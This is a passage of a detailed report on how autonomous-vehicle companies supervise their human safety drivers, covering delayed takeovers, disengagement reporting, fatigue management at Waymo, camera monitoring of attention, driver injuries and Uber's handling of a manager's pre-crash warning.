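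Engineers can feed recordings from an early takeover into a simulation to see whether the software would have braked on its own. Uber ran a similar simulation after the Tempe crash, using the recorded surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. It reported that software from September 2018 would have detected her 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. A simulation is less reliable than a real encounter, partly because a simulated pedestrian may not react to the car as a real one would. But a company has to weigh that loss of accuracy against the risk to someone on the road.

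A company could also have drivers delay taking control on a closed course, where a dummy stands in for the pedestrian. This would produce real data on the software's behaviour and teach drivers how little time they have to intervene. Developers already use both simulation and closed courses.

Project Rodeo's rule conflicts with the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance, because a driver who anticipates a failure and lets it develop in order to record it has taken on a second responsibility besides safety. Under the British guide PAS 1884, drivers learn conditions for stopping a test. These could remove much of the pressure to wait, provided that the organisation bases them on things a driver can observe, such as distance from a pedestrian, and does not expect the driver to guess how the software has interpreted the scene.

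### Did disengagement counts discourage takeovers?

Companies may also want fewer takeovers to help their reputations. California has required companies testing there to report disengagements each year. Anyone could divide a company's test miles by its disengagements and compare the result with a competitor's. A company that discouraged takeovers would look better without improving its software.

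Companies have an incentive to report fewer takeovers, but its effect on drivers is less certain. California's definition covers takeovers that were required for safe operation, so a company that wanted a lower count could decide after the drive that a takeover had only been precautionary. This would be easier than persuading drivers to hold back, and it would not put anyone at risk on the road. The incentive may therefore have affected what companies reported more than what they told drivers to do.

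California's reports also do little to explain what happened in Tempe, because Arizona had no comparable reporting rule. The governor's 2015 order required only that someone inside or outside a self-driving test car be able to direct its movement if necessary. Uber's bonus scheme did not explicitly reward operators for taking over less often, but managers may still have wanted fewer takeovers because the number of interventions is an obvious internal measure of progress.

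Proof that published counts of takeovers discouraged drivers from taking over would have to come from inside a company. It could be a message asking drivers to intervene less before the end of the reporting year, or an account from a driver whom a supervisor had criticised for being too cautious. Project Rodeo does not provide such proof. Tesla's engineers gave their reason as wanting data, and a company that wants data can tell drivers to wait before taking over whether or not anyone publishes a count.

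California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in April 2018. The new reporting requirements focus on system failures, hard braking and immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck, according to The Robot Report. Companies must also report more about collisions and the miles their vehicles travel.

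Counting hard-braking events could encourage early takeovers better than counting disengagements. In the Tempe example, a driver who acted immediately needed to brake at 0.27 g, while one who waited two seconds needed to brake more than twice as hard. If the count includes braking by safety drivers, a company that tells them to wait will tend to report more hard-braking events. In a count of disengagements, a gentle early takeover and a late emergency one each add one to the total.

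This measure could also create a bad incentive, because hard braking is sometimes the right response. A company that wanted to report fewer events might make its software slower to brake in an emergency. Uber's suppression of braking shows the danger of giving too much weight to avoiding unnecessary stops. Regulators would need to examine each event, or at least a sample, to distinguish a driver who braked late from one who responded well to a child running into the road.

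Companies have more at stake than before, because the DMV can now limit their fleet size and speed, and where and in what weather they operate. The rules also strengthen the requirements for safety cases, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. These requirements may do more to reduce late takeovers than any count, if the DMV uses them to ask companies what threshold they give drivers for taking control. A company that tells drivers to wait would then have to show, with measured response times and stopping distances, that they can still prevent a collision after waiting.

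## Crew size, side tasks, working hours and fatigue

Response times that a company measures with rested drivers may not apply to the same drivers alone in a car at midnight. Drivers' alertness depends partly on who is with them, what else they have to do and how long they have been driving, all of which the company or its contractor arranges. Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, which had a crash three months after Uber's.

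### The Waymo driver who fell asleep

In June 2018 a Waymo test driver fell asleep on a freeway near the company's office in Mountain View, California, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*. He was alone in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan and appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. His foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the ADS, so nobody was steering. He did not respond to a bell signalling manual mode or to a second alert, and the car hit the median barrier. He then woke, turned the car and drove back to the office. He was unhurt, and he no longer works for Waymo.

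The news site The Information first reported the crash, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* adds that some of these people claimed to have seen video of the driver, but it relies on the same report and so is not independent confirmation. Waymo reported moderate damage to a tyre and the bumper, and told The Information that it was "constantly improving our best practices, including those for driver attentiveness". The crash is therefore well established, and the evidence that the driver was asleep is only slightly weaker.

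Neither account describes any error by the software. The car crashed because a sleeping man had taken control without knowing it, and the warnings could only help someone awake enough to hear them. A limit on driving time would not have helped much either, since he had been driving for an hour and Uber later allowed two-hour stints.

Waymo had earlier cut its crews from two people to one, but after the crash it put a second person in the car on night shifts. By November it also had co-drivers on day shifts and was reportedly installing cameras to detect fatigue, according to Ubergizmo (2018). Ubergizmo attributes these changes to a couple of more recent traffic incidents. The Information reported that around the same time Waymo put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes, after a year in which they had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back.

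At a company meeting about the crash, someone asked whether drivers were on the road for too long. The answer was that they could take a break whenever they needed one. That only works if drivers can tell when they need a break, and they may not always be able to. Waymo staff later wrote that vigilance can fall well before a person notices any sleepiness, in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), a paper published that August on the company's approach to preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue among test drivers.

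This may also explain why few of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed reported lapses of attention. The drivers may not have noticed their lapses.

### What a second person adds

A second person provides company, besides watching the road, tagging errors and discouraging phone use. One safety driver told Quartz about working 10- to 11-hour shifts alone, some of which began in the early evening and ended well past midnight. The driver could take breaks at any time but still found it hard to stay focused with nobody to talk to and little to do except watch the road.

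Waymo nevertheless concluded that a second person did not protect drivers sufficiently against fatigue. Favaro and colleagues describe what the company learned from early investigations and from "listening sessions" with its safety drivers, whom it calls autonomous specialists. The person in the passenger seat faces forward, cannot see the driver's face clearly and may be busy with other tasks. Drivers took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and people were reluctant to report someone they felt close to. Drivers also tended to time their extra breaks to suit the other person. Some paid less attention to their own tiredness because they assumed that all was well until their colleague said otherwise. The colleague could become drowsy too, especially if watching the driver was their only task.

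These observations are plausible, but Favaro and colleagues do not say how common any of them were or compare the errors of lone drivers with those of pairs. Waymo also had a financial interest in using lone drivers, because one person per car costs less than two.

Most of the objections concern whether a colleague will notice and report fatigue, but a second person can also watch the road. Someone facing forward is well placed to spot a cyclist, though not to see the driver's eyelids droop, so the pair could prevent collisions even if neither could judge how tired the other was.

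Shared responsibility is a more serious problem if it extends to watching the road. Suppose that a driver alone would miss 20% of the car's dangerous errors, and that a colleague would notice half of those in time to shout a warning. Together they would miss 10%. But if the driver relaxed because someone else was watching, and now missed 40%, the pair would miss 20% and the company would have gained nothing from the second person. These figures are invented, but the general condition is simple. A second person makes the trial safer only if:

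**share the driver misses in company × share of those the colleague also misses < share the driver misses alone**

The colleague also has to catch errors early, because shouting a warning and understanding it both take time. In Tempe, an attentive driver had at most 2.7 seconds after the curve, and a warning would have used up part of that. Giving the colleague a second brake pedal, like a driving instructor's, would save some of the time a warning takes.

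Two qualified drivers could also swap seats every half hour, the interval that kept up performance in Mackworth's clock experiment. A lone driver would have to stop the car to take the same breaks. The driver in the passenger seat is not resting if they have to tag errors and watch for hazards, but the change of task might still break up the monotony.

Companies get conflicting advice about what two-person crews should discuss. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants them to discuss only the safe operation of the vehicle. Waymo's framework lists conversation, singing and play among the activities that might revive a tired specialist. A company could follow both by keeping singing and play for breaks, when nobody has to watch the road.

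### Who drives alone

In 2018, few companies had safety drivers work alone. Quartz cites Jalopnik's observation that "almost everyone" used two people to test self-driving cars, including Toyota, Nissan and Ford's partner Argo AI. Waymo and Uber had both moved to one person but went back to two after a crash, for at least some testing.

By 2022 Waymo's framework again provided for lone drivers. Favaro and colleagues recommend that new specialists start with a colleague, then pass an assessment and complete a set of trial assignments before they drive alone. Anyone who shows frequent or severe fatigue should have a further assessment and extra support before doing so. Drivers therefore qualify individually to work alone, whereas Uber moved to one operator per vehicle over about two months in 2017.

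Waymo's qualified specialists may drive alone only with certain software releases, but Favaro and colleagues do not say which ones. If a company reserves lone driving for its most reliable software, as seems natural, its drivers will be alone when they have the least to do.

Favaro and colleagues recognise this danger when they discuss training. They dispute the suggestion in SAE International's J3018 that people who test late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than those who test early ones. They point out that a more capable car gives its driver less to do, so companies should be careful about applying that idea to fatigue and complacency. The same caution applies to crew size.

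Waymo's framework does not cover its test trucks, which carry a technician as well as a driver and fall under separate federal fatigue rules. Few companies announce how many people ride in their test cars, so it is hard to tell how common it is in 2026 for safety drivers to work alone.

### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat. From there, a monitor cannot easily reach the steering wheel or pedals and can do little more than tell the car to stop or pull over. Stopping may be enough if the car has trouble at a junction, but not if it is drifting towards oncoming traffic, so even a fully attentive monitor may be unable to prevent a collision. Having so little to do may also make it harder to keep watching the road.

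Waymo had tried a similar seating arrangement with its most advanced prototypes, then moved its drivers back behind the wheel because of safety concerns. Tesla instead began running some of its Austin rides with no monitor.

Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during the rollout in Austin, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that one former Tesla employee alleged the testing in Texas was dangerous, citing collisions, a lack of oversight and software that was not ready. The accident record cannot show that any monitors were inattentive, because it also reflects the software and the monitors' limited controls.

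Tesla has since launched a service with its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi. Engadget reports that passengers can ask the car to pull over through the app or the touchscreen, or press a stop button between the overhead lights. They can therefore intervene much as a monitor in the passenger seat could, though they have no duty to do so.

### How Waymo tries to prevent fatigue

Waymo's framework distinguishes fatigue caused mainly by poor sleep from fatigue caused by the task. A driver can have both at once, and the effects add up. The published accounts of the 2018 crash do not cover how the driver had slept, so it is unclear which kind the driver had. The framework includes 20 measures against the two kinds, for use before, during and after a drive.

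Favaro and colleagues recommend helping to prevent fatigue by teaching specialists what causes it, how to recognise it in themselves and how to sleep well between shifts. They recommend similar lessons for trainers, support staff and test engineers. This could help a supervisor understand why a driver who has done nothing wrong needs to come off the road.

They also recommend stable working hours. If start times have to change, each shift should start later than the one before, for example by two hours a day, because people sleep better when their shifts move later than when they move earlier. A specialist should have extended time off before returning to an early start.

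### How it looks for fatigue

Waymo's specialists rate their own sleepiness over the previous five minutes when they begin or resume supervising the car. They use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). Someone who reports a 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher should consider taking a break and then fill in the survey again. Many of Cockram and colleagues' participants yawned and fidgeted, although their average rating on a similar scale was well below 6. Waymo's threshold might therefore miss drivers who are bored and a little drowsy but don't yet consider themselves sleepy.

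Favaro and colleagues do not want employers to use these ratings to judge performance, because specialists would then have a reason to exaggerate how alert they felt. This is sensible, but specialists may still hesitate to report a 7, because employers may eventually restrict or suspend their driving if fatigue keeps recurring despite support.

For that reason, Waymo does not rely on self-reports. A camera system detects closing eyes and other signs of fatigue and alerts the driver. Trained staff also watch live or nearly live video of drivers and rate their drowsiness on a five-level scale. The signs of slight drowsiness include slower blinking and longer glances. At the moderate level, a person may rub their face or stare at a fixed point. Someone very drowsy may close their eyes for two seconds or more, and someone extremely drowsy for over four.

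At 45 mph, a car travels 264 feet in four seconds, slightly more than the distance from the end of the curve to the collision point in Tempe. The raters therefore need to notice the earlier signs, while there is still time to arrange a break.

Several raters independently check each warning from the camera system. They cannot tell whether a video comes from a warning or a routine check, so the warning does not influence their ratings. If a single rater sees serious fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor acts at once, and other raters confirm the rating afterwards.

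### Side tasks meant to keep drivers awake

Waymo found that training and monitoring were not enough, so it gave its drivers side tasks to do in the car, partly to keep them awake. Favaro and colleagues cite the theory that people perform best with moderate stimulation. Uber, by contrast, treated tagging as work for the engineers and tried to keep it short.

Specialists choose to do some of the tasks themselves, such as commenting aloud on the car's driving or labelling what it encounters. If they have had little to do for a while, the system may prompt them with a question about the current driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Earlier research found that tasks like these make people more alert only briefly, so Waymo repeats them, and does so more often when the drive is monotonous or the specialist has recently missed some. It can also vary the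 timing so that experienced specialists don't learn to expect them.

This design avoids many of the problems with Uber's tablet. The system plays a question about the road only when the driver has too little to do, and the driver answers without using a screen. Uber's icons appeared just after a takeover, when the driver was busiest.

The tasks also test alertness, because a specialist who misses one may be drowsy. But specialists are free to ignore any question to deal with the road, and one who misses a question may be watching a cyclist closely. Support staff therefore need to look at the traffic before treating a missed answer as a sign of fatigue.

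If the signs do point to fatigue, the framework provides for a series of responses.

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| A specialist rates their sleepiness at 6 or more | They consider a break, then rate themselves again |
| The camera system detects fatigue | It alerts the specialist, and several raters check the video |
| A rater sees serious fatigue | A supervisor contacts the specialist and may suggest a break or have someone collect them and the car |
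| A specialist misses a question | The system may ask another, and a second miss may bring a call, an alert or a video check |
| The car switches to manual control and the specialist does nothing | A second alert sounds, then support staff may receive a warning |

The measure in the last row addresses the mistake that led to the 2018 crash, although Favaro and colleagues do not mention that crash and instead give the example of a driver who accidentally taps the accelerator after hitting a pothole. The second alert can depend on the car's speed, how control passed to the driver and whether the driver has acted since, so that it does not distract someone who has just taken over in an emergency. But the sleeping driver in 2018 did not respond to two alerts, so the warning to support staff matters more than another sound in the car. Even a quick call may come too late, because a car on a freeway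 with nobody steering can leave its lane within seconds.

Employers can also take a tired specialist off the road and assign work that is not critical to safety. Favaro and colleagues hope this will make specialists feel appreciated for speaking up. It probably will if the work pays the same as driving, but Favaro and colleagues do not discuss pay.

The framework is a detailed plan but weak evidence of what happens in Waymo's cars. Much of it is recommendations to employers, who decide on shifts and discipline. Favaro and colleagues set no maximum shift length and do not report how often specialists took extra breaks or how often raters saw someone fall asleep. They acknowledge that most research on these measures studied tasks other than supervising advanced automation.

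They also aim mainly at involuntary fatigue. Raters may flag a phone if they see one, but the measures largely don't address an alert driver who decides to watch a television programme, as the operator in Tempe apparently did.

### How long a stint can be

Waymo's 2022 paper gives measurements of drivers' behaviour only from Google's trial with its own employees in 2012 and 2013. The volunteers had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do. By the end of the trial, all of them had been clearly inattentive at some point, and some had slept at the wheel for extended periods. The company's earlier accounts were less damning and mentioned only a few people.

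Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions over 30 minutes, compared with 11% of sessions under 15 minutes. This difference appeared within two weeks of continued use.

Part of it is to be expected, because a longer drive gives a person more time to do something careless. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the short sessions averaged 10 minutes, the long ones averaged 45, and the risk of careless behaviour was the same in every minute. If 11% of the short sessions contained some, the share for the long ones should have been:

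**1 − 0.89^(45 ÷ 10) ≈ 41%**

The actual figure was 66%. A constant risk would produce that figure only if the long sessions averaged more than an hour and a half. Google's employees were mostly using the cars to commute, so they more likely became less careful as a drive went on. But this calculation assumes the session lengths, and people with long commutes may have differed from people with short ones in other ways.

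Paid safety drivers should do better than these volunteers, but they also drive for much longer. They may be limited to two hours at a stretch, or four and a half under Uber's old rules, but most of the volunteers' sessions included something careless well before two hours. Shorter stints would reduce a company's testing time, particularly with one person in the car. A company could use its video ratings to judge whether shorter stints are worthwhile, by comparing drivers' drowsiness in the first half-hour of a stint with the second and third.

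### Drivers hurt by their own cars

Fatigue and boredom are dangers when a car drives smoothly, but rough driving can also harm safety drivers. In August 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch reported complaints from drivers who were hurt when their cars braked hard. It had obtained injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

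Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to Richman. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* gives the figure as "upwards of 20". Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 across San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Most were sprains, whiplash and similar injuries, but some were serious. A driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no apparent reason. Another missed 175 days after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path.

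Engadget notes that the records are incomplete because OSHA requires companies to report only some kinds of injury. The published counts also omit the number of hours driven, so it is unclear whether 24 injuries over two years is a high rate or a low one, or whether Waymo or Zoox is the safer employer. Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the system had detected something that was not there. One said the whole system sometimes shut down, which made the car brake abruptly even at high speed.

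These reports of frequent false braking suggest that safety drivers are not always watching a car that almost never goes wrong. This braking probably keeps drivers awake, but it may not make them better at their job. However closely they watch, they can do little to prevent it because the car brakes before they can react. They may also come to assume that any sudden braking is a mistake and press the accelerator to avoid being hit from behind, which would be disastrous if the car had braked for children.

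The injuries show that the false alarms Uber feared when it suppressed emergency braking do hurt people. Making a car quicker to brake protects pedestrians, but it also exposes test drivers to injury from needless braking until the software can tell real hazards from imaginary ones.

Richman reports that a safety driver was injured when a Waymo car unexpectedly reversed and the steering wheel spun quickly, caught his hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Safety drivers who have heard of this accident may prefer to keep their hands further from the wheel, which would make takeovers slower.

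### Contractors

Chu and colleagues concluded from interviews in China that safety drivers, as front-line workers, are forced to take on risks that have built up elsewhere in the industry. The American injury records support this for physical risks, since safety drivers get whiplash when the car brakes, and engineers decide how readily it does so.

Waymo's safety drivers usually work for a contractor, so the two companies divide responsibility for working conditions. Waymo develops the software and recommends how to manage fatigue, while the contractor sets the roster, decides whether a tired driver can do other work and disciplines those who keep getting tired.

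During the pandemic and the California wildfires in 2020, Waymo and its competitor Cruise let their contractors, Transdev and Aerotek, decide when it was safe to test and how to respond to drivers' concerns, according to an article on TechYes (2020). Backup drivers said they felt "expendable" to these contractors. According to the same article, Waymo kept paying its contract workers to stay at home, while Cruise laid off some operational staff. The article is weak evidence because it is an anonymous repost.

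Contractors are not necessarily worse employers, but their drivers have to go to them to report tiredness or refuse a shift, and a contractor may not want to disappoint its client, the developer. To address this, Waymo's framework recommends several ways to raise a concern, including anonymous surveys and direct conversations with a supervisor. These are most useful if the developer also sees the reports, because the contractor can replace the driver but only the developer can change the software or cancel the test.

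## How companies check on drivers and manage the risk

A developer that leaves hiring and rosters to a contractor can still see how its safety drivers behave, because the cameras are in its own cars. Uber had cameras before the Tempe crash but rarely reviewed the footage. Cameras make a difference only if the company decides what counts as looking away, who hears about it and what happens to the driver afterwards.

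### How a camera measures attention

A monitoring system can measure the driver's body or behaviour, or the movement of the vehicle. Sensors attached to the body can record heart rhythm or brain activity, but they are expensive and intrusive, as *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* notes. Steering patterns can reveal a drowsy driver in an ordinary car, but not in a test vehicle, where the software steers. A sensor in the wheel can detect the driver's hands, but most people who crashed in the last of the Volvo experiments had their hands on the wheel. The remaining option is to use cameras, which follow the driver's head, eyes and blinking.

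The simplest camera system times how long the driver looks away from the road and sounds an alert after a set limit. It may not reliably distinguish a driver checking a side street for cyclists from one reading a message on the passenger seat.

The researchers who followed seven safety drivers lap by lap in Sydney tried to solve this by comparing the direction of the driver's head with what was around the car. An infrared camera found points on the driver's face, and software calculated how far the head had turned left or right. The car's own cameras and lidar located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. An object counted as observed if the driver was facing it, and as half observed if it was slightly off to one side. The researchers then used a clustering program, which groups similar cases, to sort the laps into regular and low attention according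 to how much the driver had observed at a busy T-junction.

In one lap with regular attention, the driver observed 29% of the vehicle detections and 75% of the pedestrian detections. In one lap with low attention, the figures were 6% and 58%. Even a driver paying regular attention ignored most of the vehicles, which is reasonable because many were parked.

The program classed 10 of the 25 laps as low attention, and one driver accounted for five of them. That driver drove seven laps, while the other six drivers drove three each. Attention also declined unevenly. Four drivers had low attention on the second lap, but two of them were back to regular on the third. A company that tested each driver on only one lap could easily have misjudged which drivers had trouble staying attentive.

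Nobody independently judged whether the drivers in the low group were inattentive. The program was set up to find two groups, so it would have produced a lower one even if every driver had watched carefully. The fall after the first lap is still interesting because the program sorted laps by what drivers observed, not by when they drove them.

The method has two serious weaknesses for monitoring safety drivers. It uses only the left-right angle of the head, so a driver who looks down at a phone without turning sideways appears to be facing the traffic. The operator in Tempe did roughly this. The method also relies on the car to detect the objects that the driver should look at. If the car misses a pedestrian, the driver's score does not fall for missing her too, even though the driver is there mainly to catch what the car misses.

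### When the alert should sound

The system that Uber installed after the crash reacted when a driver had looked away for "several seconds". The exact number matters. According to the NTSB, the operator in Tempe last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The last safe moment to begin full braking was between 2.0 and 1.2 seconds before the impact, depending on which of the earlier calculations is used. The table shows how much time different limits on looking away would have left her.

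| Limit on looking away | Alert sounds | Time left to look up, understand and brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds before impact | 2.0 to 2.8 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds before impact | 1.0 to 1.8 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds before impact | 0 to 0.8 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 second before impact | None |

An alert with a limit of four seconds or more would almost certainly have come too late during that glance. Preventing the crash would then have depended on how she or a supervisor responded to alerts earlier in the drive.

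If the limit is very short, the alert will sound when drivers check a mirror, read a road sign or enter a tag. Drivers who hear it mostly when they have done nothing wrong will learn to ignore it. They may also learn how long they can look away without setting it off. Under a three-second limit, a driver could still follow a television programme by looking at it for two seconds at a time. Only seven of the operator's 23 glances in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or longer.

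A limit on the total time spent looking away would deal with this better. While the car was moving, the operator looked down for about 20 seconds in an average minute. A system that allowed, say, 10 seconds in any minute would have flagged her repeatedly, however short each glance was. A company could use both limits, with an immediate chime for a long look and a message to the supervisor for too many short ones.

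Supervisors have to read a report while there is still time to help the driver. If a report arrives at ten in the evening and the supervisor doesn't watch the video until the next morning, the driver has finished the shift unsupervised. Waymo's framework for managing fatigue handles this better than Uber's arrangement because it provides for staff who watch live or nearly live video and can call the driver.

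Gaze limits do not measure whether a driver understands what is happening. In the Volvo experiments, some people looked towards the object and still hit it. A company therefore needs a separate test of whether drivers act, such as unannounced faults on a closed course. These tests can identify drivers who have perfect gaze scores but brake late, whom the cameras would miss.

### Coaching, punishment and what drivers admit

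Before the crash, Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations, although the penalty for touching a phone was dismissal. Operators had little apparent reason to report themselves, so Uber could not have judged from a lack of reports whether the rule was working.

Punishment makes most sense for conduct that drivers choose, such as putting a phone in the console before setting off. If a company only has a chat with a driver who does this, it signals to the others that the phone ban is optional. But drivers don't choose to let their minds wander in the second hour, or to stare at a lorry for half a minute without realising it. Threatening them is unlikely to keep them alert, and it gives them a good reason not to report a shift pattern that may be affecting the whole team.

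The NTSB thought regular video reviews could have uncovered phone use at Uber and shown whether operators were keeping their hands over the wheel. It thought supervisors could also have used the reviews to coach operators through the complacency it considered likely in this job. Enforcement and coaching conflict, though, because drivers may not believe that footage is for coaching if a colleague has lost her job over it. A company can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which findings lead to discipline, telling drivers, and keeping to those rules. For example, it might dismiss people for hand-held phone use but promise not to punish anyone who reports a lapse before the camera system detects it.

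A company can check whether drivers trust the promise by comparing the lapses they report with those reviewers find in randomly chosen footage. If reviewers find fifty and drivers report none, drivers are either unaware of their lapses or afraid to mention them. If reports rise while the number found in the footage stays the same, the arrangement is probably working, though a manager who counted only the reports would think drivers were lapsing more often.

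### One inattentive driver in a safety management system

A chime corrects one driver for a moment, but if three drivers on the late shift set it off every night, the company needs to find out why. A safety management system (SMS) is meant to make somebody responsible for doing that. The NTSB describes four parts of an SMS: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. The US aviation regulator promotes this framework, and road transport has also adopted it. The NTSB found Uber lacking in all four parts.

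A company's policy sets the rule and assigns responsibility for it. A ban on phones is too narrow to prevent inattention, because drivers can also daydream or look out of the side window. A better rule would state how long a driver may look away, what the supervisor must do when someone exceeds that limit, and who can stop a test. The person who can stop a test should not be the head of operations, who at Uber was also the safety manager.

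Uber could have managed the risk of removing the second operator by first estimating how many of the car's dangerous errors a pair would miss and how many one person would miss. It would then have had to consider the removal together with its decisions to switch off Volvo's automatic braking (to avoid possible interference between the radars) and to suppress its own software's emergency braking. Each of the three decisions had a technical or practical reason, but together they left one person as almost the only protection against a collision. The NTSB considered the removal of the second operator "even more significant" for this reason.

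Assurance means checking whether the precautions work. Uber's spot checks could not show how drivers behaved when nobody had complained. Random checks could have, and they would not have needed much footage. Suppose that a reviewer had looked at ten randomly chosen moments from the last drive of the operator in Tempe. She was looking down for 34% of the time, so the chance of not catching her once is:

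**0.66^10 ≈ 1.6%**

One look down would prove little, because she might have been entering a tag. But the reviewer would expect to see three or four in ten, enough to justify watching the whole drive.

Uber's 16 supervisors in Tempe could have watched ten 10-second clips of each of the 254 operators every week in about seven hours total, or less than half an hour per supervisor. Finding the clips and writing up the results would have taken longer, but the workload is a poor excuse for not having done it.

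Promotion covers training and communication. Companies can tell drivers that complacency is dangerous, but it would probably be more persuasive to show them what last month's reviews found, with faces obscured, and what the company changed as a result. Drivers also need to be able to tell the company what they notice. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that companies train everyone who works in the vehicle to document concerns about safety and performance, and encourage them to share these openly.

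### Arguing that drivers are attentive enough

A safety management system (SMS) covers the whole company, while a safety case covers a particular operation. The safety case for a supervised trial has to show that the drivers will correct enough of the car's dangerous errors. It can follow Koopman and Osyk's conditions, which concern the drivers' alertness, their responses and the way the car fails.

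A company can use randomly sampled video to support the claim that its drivers stay alert, and faults injected on a closed course to support the claim that they respond properly. To support the claim that the car leaves drivers enough time to respond, engineers can list the dangerous errors from recent drives and work out how many seconds each gave the driver. If a common error left less than a second, even an attentive driver would have too little time, and the company needs to change the software or the route.

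The share of errors that drivers miss is the hardest number to establish. Suppose a company wants to show that its drivers miss no more than 5%. If they missed 5%, the chance that they would catch all of *n* errors is 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. So the company could be reasonably confident after its drivers caught 59 dangerous errors in a row. That might take a few weeks early in development, but about 59,000 hours of driving once the car fails dangerously only once in 1,000 hours. The operator in Tempe had supervised the ADS for 152 hours in her whole time at Uber, so she might well never have encountered such an error.

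A company can inject 59 faults on a closed course in a few days, but the drivers will expect them. It can also search months of recordings for real errors, but by the time it has enough, the software and the drivers' habits will have changed. A convincing safety case would use both kinds of evidence and explain why the difference between them is small enough to tolerate.

An average can also hide the most dangerous drivers. Suppose ten of Uber's 254 operators had missed half of the dangerous errors and the others had missed none. If they all drove the same amount, the average would have been about 2%, well within the limit, even though ten drivers were barely supervising their cars. The safety case therefore needs results for individual drivers, or at least a check on the worst of them.

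Published safety cases do not go into this much detail about safety drivers. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division in 2021, has published a framework built on claims such as that its vehicles are safe both in normal operation and when something breaks. Waymo explained its approach in 2023, mainly for cars with nobody at the wheel. Both companies focus mainly on whether the vehicle is fit to drive. That is the right question for a driverless service, but a supervised trial has a safety driver because the vehicle is not yet fit to drive alone.

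Waymo's fatigue framework comes closer to a safety case for drivers, but it includes no results. Uber's safety management system (SMS) would have been a useful comparison. The NTSB reported that Uber expected to complete it by 2024, but Uber sold its self-driving division before then.

### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving division, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller had worked on Google's self-driving project, so he was comparing Uber with a competitor he knew.

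He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had performed poorly. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as saying that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He also complained that operators were rarely fired, even after repeated infractions for poor driving, and that several did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Gizmodo quotes his account of a test car that drove along a pavement for several metres. He said that colleagues had essentially ignored the incident until he spoke up, and that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks over it.

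The Information checked Miller's claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees, according to Gizmodo. That is strong support for his general account, but one of his figures is hard to reconcile with the official record. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", or about a dozen cases that month. Uber's records for the NTSB average only about two crashes and incidents a month. Uber's list probably covers only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller also counted damage that operators caused when driving manually. If so, he had found a problem with the drivers that a list of autonomous crashes would not show.

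Miller proposed shrinking the fleet, putting more than one backup driver in each car and giving lower-level staff the right to stop testing, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*. Uber adopted similar precautions when it returned to public roads nine months later.

The executives reportedly did not reply. Miller's superior told him the team would look into it, and Miller left the company three days after sending the email. Uber later said its internal safety review after the crash covered the information in the email, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

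The warning reached the head of the division, but nothing happened. Uber could have put a second person back in the car or parked some of the fleet while it investigated, without redesigning its testing programme. In the executives' defence, five days is a short time for a redesign, and large companies receive many complaints that are not followed by a fatal crash. But Miller also wrote that it had taken two weeks to investigate a near-collision in late 2017, which suggests that Uber was slow even when the danger was obvious.

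A working SMS would have made someone responsible for responding to the email by a deadline. Someone outside the operations department would have had to decide whether testing could continue in the meantime and record why, though that decision might still have been wrong. As it was, a manager who had worked at a competitor wrote directly to the top of the division and could not get an answer. An hourly-paid operator worried about falling asleep had even less reason to expect one.

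### What governments ask for

In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, require a safety assessment from anyone testing on public roads and judge whether each company had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the driver. These assessments were voluntary at the time. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 had a testing permit in California alone. NHTSA encouraged companies only to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers.

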